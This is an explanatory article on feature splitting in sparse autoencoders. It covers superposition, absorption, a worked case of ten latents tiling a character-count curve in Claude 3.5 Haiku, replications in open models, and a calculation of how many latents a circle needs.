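# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders: when several features reconstruct one simple quantity

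## Sparse autoencoders and the splitting of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few of them. Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several entries for what a smaller one covers with a single entry. For example, a small dictionary may have one entry for text in a certain format, while a larger one has three and a still larger one has many more. The term now also covers cases where several overlapping entries together track a single quantity, such as a position or a count.

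### Neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, and it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Such a vector is hard to interpret one number at a time. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, and neurons only occasionally represent a single concept, such as French or negation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a reader learns very little from knowing that one of them is active.

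The linear representation hypothesis proposes a different unit. A property of the text (a feature) corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the neurons at once, and the activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

x ≈ v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

Here each w is the direction of one feature, and each v is the strength of that feature in the current text. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite the finding that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as expected if gender and royalty each have a direction.

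A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra properties by using directions that are almost perpendicular. When one feature is present, a readout along a neighbouring direction then picks up a little of it, which is called interference. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, which means that each is absent from most inputs.

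*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example in which a single number carries two features, A and B. The number goes up by 1 when A is present and down by 1 when B is present, so a positive value means A and a negative value means B. The code fails only when A and B occur together and cancel. If each is independently present on 5% of inputs, that happens on one in 400 inputs.

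Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such codes in small networks. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but kept more than two, along overlapping directions, when the features were sparse. Superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models, though most work on SAEs assumes some version of it.

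### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are sparse and lie along directions, one can go looking for them: search for a set of directions such that a few of them, suitably weighted, add up to each activation vector. An SAE does this in two steps, an encoding and a decoding. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the equations are

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E turns the activation vector x into a longer list f, with one number for each unit of the dictionary. These units are the latents. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder matrix D then builds the reconstruction x̂. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, a vector of length 1 that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. The vectors b and c are constant offsets. Training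 adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets its weight.

A dictionary of two latents with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct the activation vector x = (4, 3) exactly. If the offsets are zero and each latent's encoder direction is the same as its decoder direction, the activations are 4 and 3, the reconstruction is 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3), and the error is zero. L0, the number of active latents, is 2, and L1, the sum of their activations, is 7. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7. Switching off the latent for (0, 1) would raise the loss, because it would reduce the penalty by 0.3 but add an error of 3² = 9. If the vector were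 (4, 0.04), switching off the same latent would lower the loss, because it would reduce the penalty by 0.004 and add an error of only 0.0016.

SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. An L1 dictionary adds the sum of the activations to the loss, as above. A TopK dictionary keeps only the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU dictionary gives each latent a learned threshold, below which its output is zero, and penalizes the number of active latents.

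A latent is not necessarily a feature. A feature is something the model represents, while a latent is a unit of the tool that describes the model, though many papers call both "features". Shi and colleagues use separate terms because the method is meant to test whether the latents match the model's features. Researchers also choose the size of a dictionary. One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are ever active, but neither figure is a count of what the model represents.

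### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately studied a tiny language model, with one layer and 512 neurons in its main processing block. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

The latents formed clusters, which gained members as the dictionaries grew. The best-known example is base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three that together covered the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

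Two of the three latents were easy to identify, since one responded mostly to letters in base64 and the other to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary readable text, a distinction they had not been looking for. Their clue was the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

The latents for letters and for digits made largely the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to tokenization. Two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so a single-digit token is a sign that something other than a digit comes next.

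Other clusters were less tidy. The smallest dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and larger dictionaries had separate ones for "the" in machine learning and for "the" in abstract algebra and topology. The machine learning latent promotes words like "dataset" and "classifier". These refinements do not form a tree, because latents both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next. Larger dictionaries also add latents that are not fragments of old ones. When *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for the language model GPT-2, 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller.

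Bricken and colleagues left open the possibility that there is no right number of latents. On some of the theories they considered, there is no "correct number of features". On others there is one, but missing it does little harm, because a dictionary of the wrong size still shows the same features at a coarser or finer grain.

### Four things that share the name

The word "splitting" has since come to cover four different things, and they are not equally worrying.

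In the simplest kind of feature splitting, a category divides into subcategories. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that is replaced by separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. This can be a loss if the model uses the general category, but such splitting can also be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a small l. They did not consider this a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find and some purposes call for the finer distinction.

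A continuous quantity behaves differently because it has no subcategories. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes on points from a circle. Each latent covered one arc, and the arcs got shorter as the number of latents increased. The loss kept falling slowly through dozens of latents. The boundaries between arcs depend on the dictionary, since all points of a circle are alike. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text as a continuous quantity of this kind.

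Near-duplicates are latents whose decoder directions almost coincide, and they can exist without any feature having split. An L1 penalty does little to discourage them, because two identical latents with activation 2 each give the same reconstruction and the same penalty as one latent with activation 4. They are usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) counts the latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeds a chosen threshold.

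Michaud and colleagues found many such pairs in an L1 dictionary for the image-recognition network Inception-v1. They found few in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. In the one Gemma Scope dictionary where they followed up the closest pairs, one feature in each pair was dead, meaning it never activated across more than 250 million tokens. High similarity alone doesn't show that two features are duplicates, because features that finely tile a curve also lie close together. According to *Beyond SAEs* (2026), duplicates can inflate scores for how well dictionaries from separate training runs agree.

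Absorption is the case most likely to mislead, because the general latent still looks right but fails to activate on some tokens it should cover. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" was active there instead, and it also carried the information about the first letter. Someone using the "starts with S" latent as a detector would miss such words without any warning. The cause is again the pressure to use few latents, which favors one active latent over two.

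### Two early readings

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them close together in the model because they have similar effects. A smaller dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature separately, so it returns averages, and the single base64 latent would be an average of many true features. On this view, the finest latents are the model's own features, and splitting occurs because a larger dictionary separates features that a smaller one averaged together.

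On the rival reading, the model's features are few and general, and the fine latents are composites that training produces because they lower the sparsity penalty. The vector (4, 3) from the earlier example shows how. Suppose that (1, 0) stands for the word "the" and (0, 1) for a text about physics, and that the model represents nothing else. Reconstructing (4, 3) from these two directions incurs a penalty of 0.7. An added latent with decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) can reconstruct (4, 3) exactly on its own with an activation of 5, which lowers the penalty to 0.5. This requires the encoder to keep the other two latents off when both properties are present, which it can do. The dictionary now has a latent for "the" in physics texts, although the model has not changed.

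Bricken and colleagues recognized this possibility. They had found hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts, and granted that their L1 penalty might be pushing too far towards sparsity. They still believed that some of these latents were real, because learning such specific features would help the model predict text. If the model stored "the" and physics separately, its prediction would be the sum of what usually follows "the" and what usually occurs in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text allows a sharper prediction than that sum.

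This is a decent argument that such features would be useful, but it doesn't show that any given latent is one of them. The different effects of the base64 latents don't show it either, because a composite of "base64" and "digit" would also lower the odds of a further digit if the "digit" direction does so by itself. An effect beyond the sum of the two directions' separate effects would count as evidence.

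Later work has mostly weakened the inference from splitting to true features. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made up of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two things to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved more generally that when a dictionary with an L1 penalty is at an optimum, no latent is active only when another one is, unless their directions coincide. Such a dictionary therefore cannot contain both a latent for "labrador" and a latent for "dog" that is active on all dogs. It has to divide dogs into mutually exclusive kinds, regardless of how the network itself stores them.

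The proof concerns an idealised dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, but the rule also held for every one of 14 million pairs of latents in the one trained SAE that Dorrell checked, on GPT-2. So the splitting of "dog" is no evidence about how the model represents dogs. But the result does not prove the composite reading, because the dictionary would look much the same if the model had a separate feature for labradors.

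Both readings also require a definite list of features, whether long or short, and a quantity that varies smoothly may not have one. Bricken and colleagues also raised this possibility, using the idea of a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which the value of a quantity changes. They noted that some manifolds have no unique description as a finite number of separate directions, and wondered whether this was why their latents kept splitting. If so, the finest latents are neither the true features nor composites of simpler ones.

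When several latents together reconstruct one quantity, the description they give may be false, meaning that the model does not use those pieces or anything that corresponds to them, or it may be true but needlessly complicated. Evidence for one of these faults is not necessarily evidence for the other.

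## A worked case: the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Line breaking provides an unusually complete example of several latents sharing one quantity. Emails, source code, scanned articles and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a language model that learns from them has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found ten latents for the number of characters since the last line break. They then found the curve in the model's activations that these latents approximate, which makes it possible to compare the two.

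### The task and the dictionary

Line breaking is easy for a person who can see the page, but a language model receives only tokens, without their character counts or the line width. To predict a line break, the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the current length from it, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

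In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters long. The current line has reached 42 characters with the word "called", and the likely next word is "aluminum". That word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the right prediction is a newline. Haiku gives the newline token a probability of 0.79.

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

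The researchers first looked for the mechanism without dictionaries and mostly failed. They trained probes, which are simple readouts fitted to predict a chosen quantity from the activation vectors, but they chose the wrong quantities. They did not yet know that Haiku represents the width separately from the count, or that it does so on the newline tokens.

They got further using a crosscoder with 10 million latents. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a crosscoder is an SAE variant that reads and reconstructs several layers at once instead of one.

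### Ten latents for one count

On the word "called", two of the active latents seemed to depend on the position in the line. One was active at counts of roughly 35 to 55 characters, the other at roughly 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues then looked for similar latents by averaging the activity of every latent at each count. The average activity of ten latents varied smoothly and strongly with the count.

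Each of the ten latents is active over one stretch of the line, its receptive field. The fields overlap, so two or three latents are active at a time, and the fields are wider at higher character counts. This pattern resembles that of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

The usual way to interpret a latent is to read the passages that activate it most. Using this method, the researchers found dozens of latents vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, but could not tell them apart until they plotted the latents' activity against the character count.

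Each latent's field is 20 characters wide, but the overlap between fields gives the precision needed for a task in which one character can matter. In an idealised pair, latent A is active from 35 to 55 characters and peaks at 45, and latent B is active from 45 to 65 and peaks at 55. Between the two peaks, their activities follow a sine curve, which is roughly the pattern in Haiku.

| Count | Activity of A | Activity of B |
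|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 47 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Latent A alone can't distinguish a count of 40 from a count of 50, because its activity is 0.71 at both. Latent B can, because it is off at 40. Between the peaks, the ratio of the two activities gives the exact count, although neither latent responds only to that count.

The reconstruction changes just as smoothly, rotating from A's decoder direction to B's as the count goes from 45 to 55. If the two directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction keeps a length of 1 and traces a quarter of a circle. Two latents can reproduce this entire curve, whereas a dictionary of isolated points would need a latent for every count. In Haiku the path is less regular, because neighbouring decoder directions are not perpendicular and a third latent is sometimes active.

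### The curve underneath

This smooth hand-over made the researchers suspect that the ten latents were approximating something continuous. To look for it, they averaged Haiku's layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most.

Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Within that six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a single curve that resembles a helix in the first three dimensions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. Position along the curve represents the character count, so the curve is a feature manifold with one intrinsic dimension, though it bends through six.

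Gurnee and colleagues next rebuilt the activation vectors from the ten latents alone and averaged the results, as before. The rebuilt curve stays close to the original, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. They compare it to a spline, a smooth-looking curve made of a few short segments. Ten latents are enough for 150 counts because each segment covers many counts.

A linear probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1 (an R² of 1 is a perfect prediction). This result is consistent with a much simpler description, in which Haiku stores the count along a single direction, with larger counts further out.

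A linear probe can predict the count well even if the model represents it along a curve. On a helix with points (cos t, sin t, t), for example, the third coordinate gives t exactly, although the points do not lie on a line. The probe works as long as some weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily with the count, however the curve bends in other directions. So the high R² shows that the count is easy to read out, but gives little information about the shape of the model's representation.

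The readout is also less exact than an R² of 0.985 suggests. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that R² would mean a typical error of about five characters. A second set of probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of five. Five characters is the length of a short word, so the model's estimate is still rough at this stage. The probes' similarity curves become more sharply peaked over the next few layers.

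### Testing whether the model uses it

A curve found in the activations may play no part in the model's predictions, so Gurnee and colleagues tested in two ways whether this one does.

The first was ablation. At one early layer, they removed the part of each activation vector that lay in the count subspace and measured how much worse Haiku's predictions became. The effect was large only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. They cautioned that a subspace can carry unrelated features in superposition, in which case removing it would damage those too. They thought this less likely here because the count subspace is active on almost every token and so is far from sparse.

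In a second, more precise test, they subtracted the average activation vector for a count of 42 at "called" in the aluminum example and added the average for another count. They did the same at the word before, with a count six characters lower to keep the two positions consistent, and repeated the swap in three adjacent early layers. Changing the vectors only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

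The two interventions are good evidence that Haiku uses the position along the curve, but weaker evidence about the ten latents, because they acted on the subspace or on averages within it and did not switch individual latents on or off. The results would fit equally well with a dictionary that divided the same curve into seven or twenty pieces.

### Why not a single direction?

The paper gives several reasons why storing the count along a single direction, though simpler, would work badly for the model. Each step along the line would have to be large enough to stand out from the noise, and the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Such a wide range of lengths causes trouble in transformers like Haiku. Transformers also rescale activation vectors to a standard length, which removes most of the difference between points on the same ray. Points on a curve can all have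 similar lengths and still differ in direction.

Comparing the count with the line width is a further difficulty. Haiku checks whether the two are close using attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a score, the dot product of a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from the earlier one. If the count and the width each lay along one direction, the score would be proportional to their product. At a count of 42, that product would be 2,100 for a line width of 50 and 4,200 for a width of 100, so the score would be higher for the line that is much further from its end.

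The same operation works on a circle. The dot product of two points depends on the angle between them and is largest when they coincide. Rotating one set of points moves that peak, so the score is highest when the count is, say, five below the width.

Two dimensions would be enough for the rotation, but more dimensions leave room for more bends, which increase the distance between neighbouring counts. The bends also have a side effect called ringing. The vectors for 60 and 65 are similar, those for counts somewhat further apart point in partly opposite directions, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again.

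They got the same pattern from an artificial example, in which they took 150 vectors around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressed them into five dimensions as faithfully as possible. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The decoder directions of the ten latents show ringing too, so similarity between two of these latents is partly a result of packing a long curve into few dimensions.

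### How attention heads build and rotate the curve

The input doesn't contain the count, so the model has to compute it. In a January 2026 version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues describe the simplest counter that a single attention head could implement. The head puts all its attention on the last newline by default, and moves a fixed share of it to each later token. Each of those tokens adds a vector in the same direction, with a length equal to the number of characters in the token. The length of the output vector is then proportional to the count. This represents the count along a single direction, which would work poorly for the model.

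Haiku instead combines the outputs of several heads. Five important heads in its first layer each write roughly along a ray, but they respond over different parts of the line of text, so their outputs add up to a curve. For example, if one head moves the sum in one direction early in the line and another moves it in a different direction later, the path bends. A single head cannot produce this bend from inputs that lie along a straight line, because its output is only a weighted sum of them.

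One of the five heads attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. During these tokens, it writes a vector that represents a count of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. After that, it spreads its attention over the last several tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it writes a count of about 40, the length of eight five-character tokens. It adjusts this estimate down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

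Each head therefore gives only a crude estimate, but their sum is accurate. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads use the first layer's estimate as well as the token lengths. Attention changes the count representation about four times as much as the MLP blocks do. These blocks are the model's other main components, and the paper's account omits them.

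The line width has its own curve, on the newline tokens, and its own family of latents. Before any head acts on them, the two curves are only loosely aligned. The vectors for equal counts and widths are the most similar, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Certain "boundary heads" rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the similarity rises to nearly 1. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever its width. A random head from the same layer shows almost none of this alignment.

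The output of one boundary head is not enough to determine the remaining space. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has three boundary heads in that layer, each with a different offset, and their summed outputs form a two-dimensional curve on which all the values of the remaining space are distinct. The researchers repeated the ablation and the substitution on this second curve, with similar results.

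Near the end of the model, the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, such a boundary gave a position with a newline a higher score than a position without one 91% of the time.

The researchers also used this account of the heads to disrupt Haiku's newline prediction. Some counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in a common format for listing changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, those heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the newline properly. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly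 disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and many of those also drew the heads' attention away.

### The same curve in other dictionaries

The number ten could be an accident of one dictionary. In Michaud and colleagues' circle example, the arcs kept getting shorter as the number of latents grew, so a larger dictionary might also split the character count into more than ten latents.

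Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes for Haiku. All three had count latents with very similar receptive fields, including the gradual widening, and similar relations between their decoder directions. The researchers call this division of the curve "in some sense canonical" and take it as evidence that larger dictionaries do not tile this particular manifold ever more finely. They suggest this is because a line, unlike a circle, has a beginning, so a count near zero gives the tiling a fixed place to start.

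This is a hypothesis, and the evidence is limited to three dictionaries for one model. Those dictionaries do show that a larger dictionary does not always have more latents for a continuous quantity.

Some splitting still occurred, along a different dimension. Three latents were active over about the same range, roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active whatever the line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active on lines that were about to end. So the extra latents combined a range of counts with a range of widths, rather than dividing the count into smaller intervals.

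Such a combination is ambiguous in the same way as the latent for "the" in physics texts. Haiku may well represent it, since a count of 40 has different consequences in a narrow line than in a wide one, but the response curves alone cannot rule out a composite.

### Two descriptions and a complexity tax

The character count in Haiku can thus be described by the activities of ten latents or by a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard these descriptions as two views of the same object, equivalent except for the reconstruction error.

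The latent and curve descriptions are also equivalent for the computation. In terms of latents, a boundary head is a table of how strongly each width latent combines with each count latent, for example "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" with "the current count is 35 to 50". In terms of curves, the head performs a rotation. If the count and the width had ten latents each, describing three heads would take 300 table entries, 100 per head, or three rotations.

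Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a complexity tax. They say the latents can accurately describe the computation, but someone who looks only at the latents understands it "in a needlessly complicated way". A reader of the table could predict what the head does for any pair of latents without noticing that every entry follows from one rule.

The researchers still consider the dictionary useful. It found the relevant quantities without anyone naming them in advance, which their probing had failed to do, and they doubt they would have understood the mechanism without it. Finding the curve came later and took a lot of manual work. It was feasible only because a program can compute the character count for any text. For the parts of the task that concern meaning, such as which word comes next, they had no geometric description and relied on latents alone.

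This is about the clearest case available for judging whether split latents are false or merely complicated, and it mostly supports "complicated". The ten latents reconstruct a curve that experiments show the model uses, but this supports only the group as a whole. The experiments don't show that Haiku treats the range from 35 to 55 characters as a unit, and the smoothness of the curve suggests that it doesn't.

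### Replications in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other groups have looked for the same structure in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

Most of the newer models had learned to break lines, and size was not the deciding factor. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Linear probes for the character count peaked at an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The averages at each count again formed an ordered curve in the models with strong probe results.

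Unlike in Haiku, the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, and in one model the best layer was the eighteenth. In the stronger models, three dimensions held 94% to 98% of the variance, while Haiku's curve took six to reach 95%. The results are not fully comparable, because the documents in the replication all had the same width.

Sinii and Balagansky also searched openly available SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. They found latents whose activation rises to a peak at a certain character count and then falls, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. The peaks of the 20 most position-dependent latents covered almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions often missed the latents' role, much as reading examples had missed the role of the features in Haiku.

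For Llama and Gemma, the space spanned by the selected latents contained nearly the whole curve. This is an easier test than the one in Haiku, which used the latents' actual activities, because the space can contain the curve even if those activities do not trace it. All of this work was also correlational.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran the missing causal test in Llama-3.1-8B. Three dimensions accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the averages at layer 5. Removing them raised the average error in placing a line break from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect.

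Their other results seem to weaken the case for the helix itself. They trained three probes whose outputs trace an ideal helix, and removed those three directions instead. The effect was small at widths up to 150, even though the count can be read from these directions quite well. This intervention supports the lesson from the linear probe that a model does not necessarily depend on a direction just because researchers can get a good readout from it.

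The ideal helix also stops fitting beyond the range in which they defined it. It accounted for 69% of the variance among individual tokens at counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300. The curve does not make a second turn in those three dimensions. Its apparent period of about 155 characters, which Sinii and Balagansky also found, may therefore reflect the line width in the experiments more than any fixed cycle in the model.

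Todd and colleagues then trained Llama to bring its activations closer to the ideal helix, without training it on its predictions. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9. The training had evidently changed something outside the helix that reduced the error more.

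*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the rotation mechanism in a different task, where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was asked to write sentences with a given number of words. Like Haiku's boundary heads, three attention heads in one layer responded over overlapping stretches as the end of the sentence approached.

The model used the same heads when it had to infer a length from earlier strings in the prompt. Their vectors for the current position and the target length lay on similar curves, which matched best where the position reached the target, and the similarities showed ringing. This suggests that the mechanism is not specific to Haiku or to line breaks, but the check is not fully independent because two of the three authors also led the Haiku study.

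It is less clear how far the tiling by latents extends to other quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined four kinds of ordered quantity in two Gemma-2 models and one Qwen3 model, though SAEs were available only for the Gemma models. The pattern was clearest for bracket nesting depth. At one layer of the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the 20 most depth-dependent latents had a pronounced peak. The pattern was weaker for indentation and table rows, where many latents mainly marked the value zero.

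The supposed curve for bracket depth may be largely a contrast between "outside brackets" and "inside", because at the layer Bassi and Tomar plotted, the average activation vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood clearly apart. They found no orderly family of latents for the size of numbers. Some latents were selective, but their profiles were erratic and none rose or fell steadily with size. In their interventions, they measured whether a probe could still read the quantity, but not whether the model's output changed.

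None of the four replications compared dictionaries of different sizes, so the evidence that the same receptive fields recur across dictionaries still comes only from Haiku.

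## Why one curved quantity takes several directions

An SAE approximates each activation vector using only its decoder directions, with activities that are never negative and mostly zero. Under these restrictions, whether one latent can reproduce a quantity depends on whether the model represents that quantity as the length of a vector or as a position on a curve.

Suppose first that the model represents a quantity s as s times a fixed direction v. A latent with decoder direction v and activity s then reconstructs every positive value exactly. If s can also be negative, a second latent with direction −v reconstructs the negative values. More latents would not make the reconstruction more accurate.

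Now suppose the model represents the quantity as an angle θ, at the point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle. Changing one latent's activity moves the reconstruction along a ray from the origin, which meets the circle at only one point. Two latents together reach every point in the wedge between their directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the wedge becomes a cone in higher dimensions. It takes at least three directions to surround the origin, so a circle needs at least three latents, even though it has only two coordinates and a single number fixes each point on it.

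### A circle covered by N latents

We can calculate how much it helps to add latents beyond three by placing N latents at equal angles around the circle and assuming that each point gets the best possible activities. The calculation below uses elementary trigonometry and is original, not a published result.

If only one latent can be active at a time, the best choice is the one whose direction is closest to the point. For a point at an angle φ from that direction, the best activity is cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. The error is largest halfway between two neighboring latents, where φ = π/N and the error is sin(π/N). The average squared error around the circle is the share of the squared length that the reconstruction misses.

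If two neighbouring latents can be active together, they can reconstruct the point with no error. Let α = 2π/N be the angle between them, and let the point lie at an angle φ from the first. The reconstruction is exact when the first latent has activity sin(α − φ)/sin α and the second has activity sin φ/sin α. The error then no longer depends on N, but the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the two activities, still does. The penalty is 1 when the point lies in the direction of either latent and 1/cos(π/N) when it lies halfway between them, with an average of tan(π/N)/(π/N).

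| Latents | Worst error, one active | Mean squared error, one active | Mean L1 cost, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 12% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.6% | 1.006 |

When only one latent is active at a time, a few latents reconstruct a circle poorly. With five, the mean squared error is 12% of the squared radius, and the worst error is more than half the radius. Doubling the number of latents roughly halves the worst error and quarters the mean squared error. Reducing the worst error to 1% of the radius takes about 314 latents.

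With two latents active, adding more latents to the SAE lowers only the penalty. The activities always add up to at least 1, because a path made of several steps is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. With a penalty weight of 0.1, going from four latents to ten lowers the weighted penalty by 0.024 per point, going from ten to 24 lowers it by 0.003, and adding any number beyond 24 lowers it by less than 0.001 more. This agrees with the slight reductions in loss that Michaud and colleagues saw when they trained SAEs on a circle.

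The circle's shape and the limit on active latents are enough to explain why a dictionary has several latents for one quantity. Two training runs could divide that quantity at different places and both be valid, because rotating all N latents by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged.

Two neighbouring latents can reconstruct any point between them on the circle exactly because they span the circle's whole plane. When a curve also bends out of the plane, as the character-count curve in Haiku does, there is a gap between the curve and the flat wedge that two neighbouring latents can reconstruct. For a smooth curve, this gap shrinks roughly with the square of the spacing between latents, so doubling their number reduces it to about a quarter. Adding latents therefore stays useful for longer than on a circle, but each addition improves the reconstruction less.

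### Flat pieces and the limits of the encoder

The calculation assumed ideal activities, but a real SAE has to compute them with one layer of weights. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an SAE can do in terms of splines, here meaning functions assembled from simple pieces.

For an SAE, the set of active latents determines the piece. As long as that set stays the same, the encoding and decoding equations given earlier combine into one. With S for the active set,

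x̂ = D_S(E_S(x − c) + b_S) + c

where D_S and E_S contain only the columns and rows that belong to active latents. This is an affine function, meaning a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. When a latent switches on or off, a different matrix takes over. The SAE as a whole is therefore piecewise affine, often loosely called piecewise linear, and its pieces meet at flat boundaries.

The number of possible pieces can be very large. Ten ReLU latents have 1,024 possible active sets, and a TopK dictionary of ten latents with two active has 45. Most of these sets never occur on a given curve. In the circle example, where two neighbouring latents are active at a time, only ten of the 45 pairs occur.

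The three common types of SAE differ in how the reconstruction changes at a boundary. A ReLU latent's activity falls to zero before the latent switches off, so the reconstruction has a kink but no jump. A JumpReLU latent's activity drops from its threshold straight to zero, so the reconstruction jumps by the threshold times the decoder direction. In a TopK dictionary, one latent replaces another when their activities are equal, and the reconstruction jumps from one decoder direction towards the other. With ten TopK latents on the unit circle and one active at a time, each jump has length 0.59.

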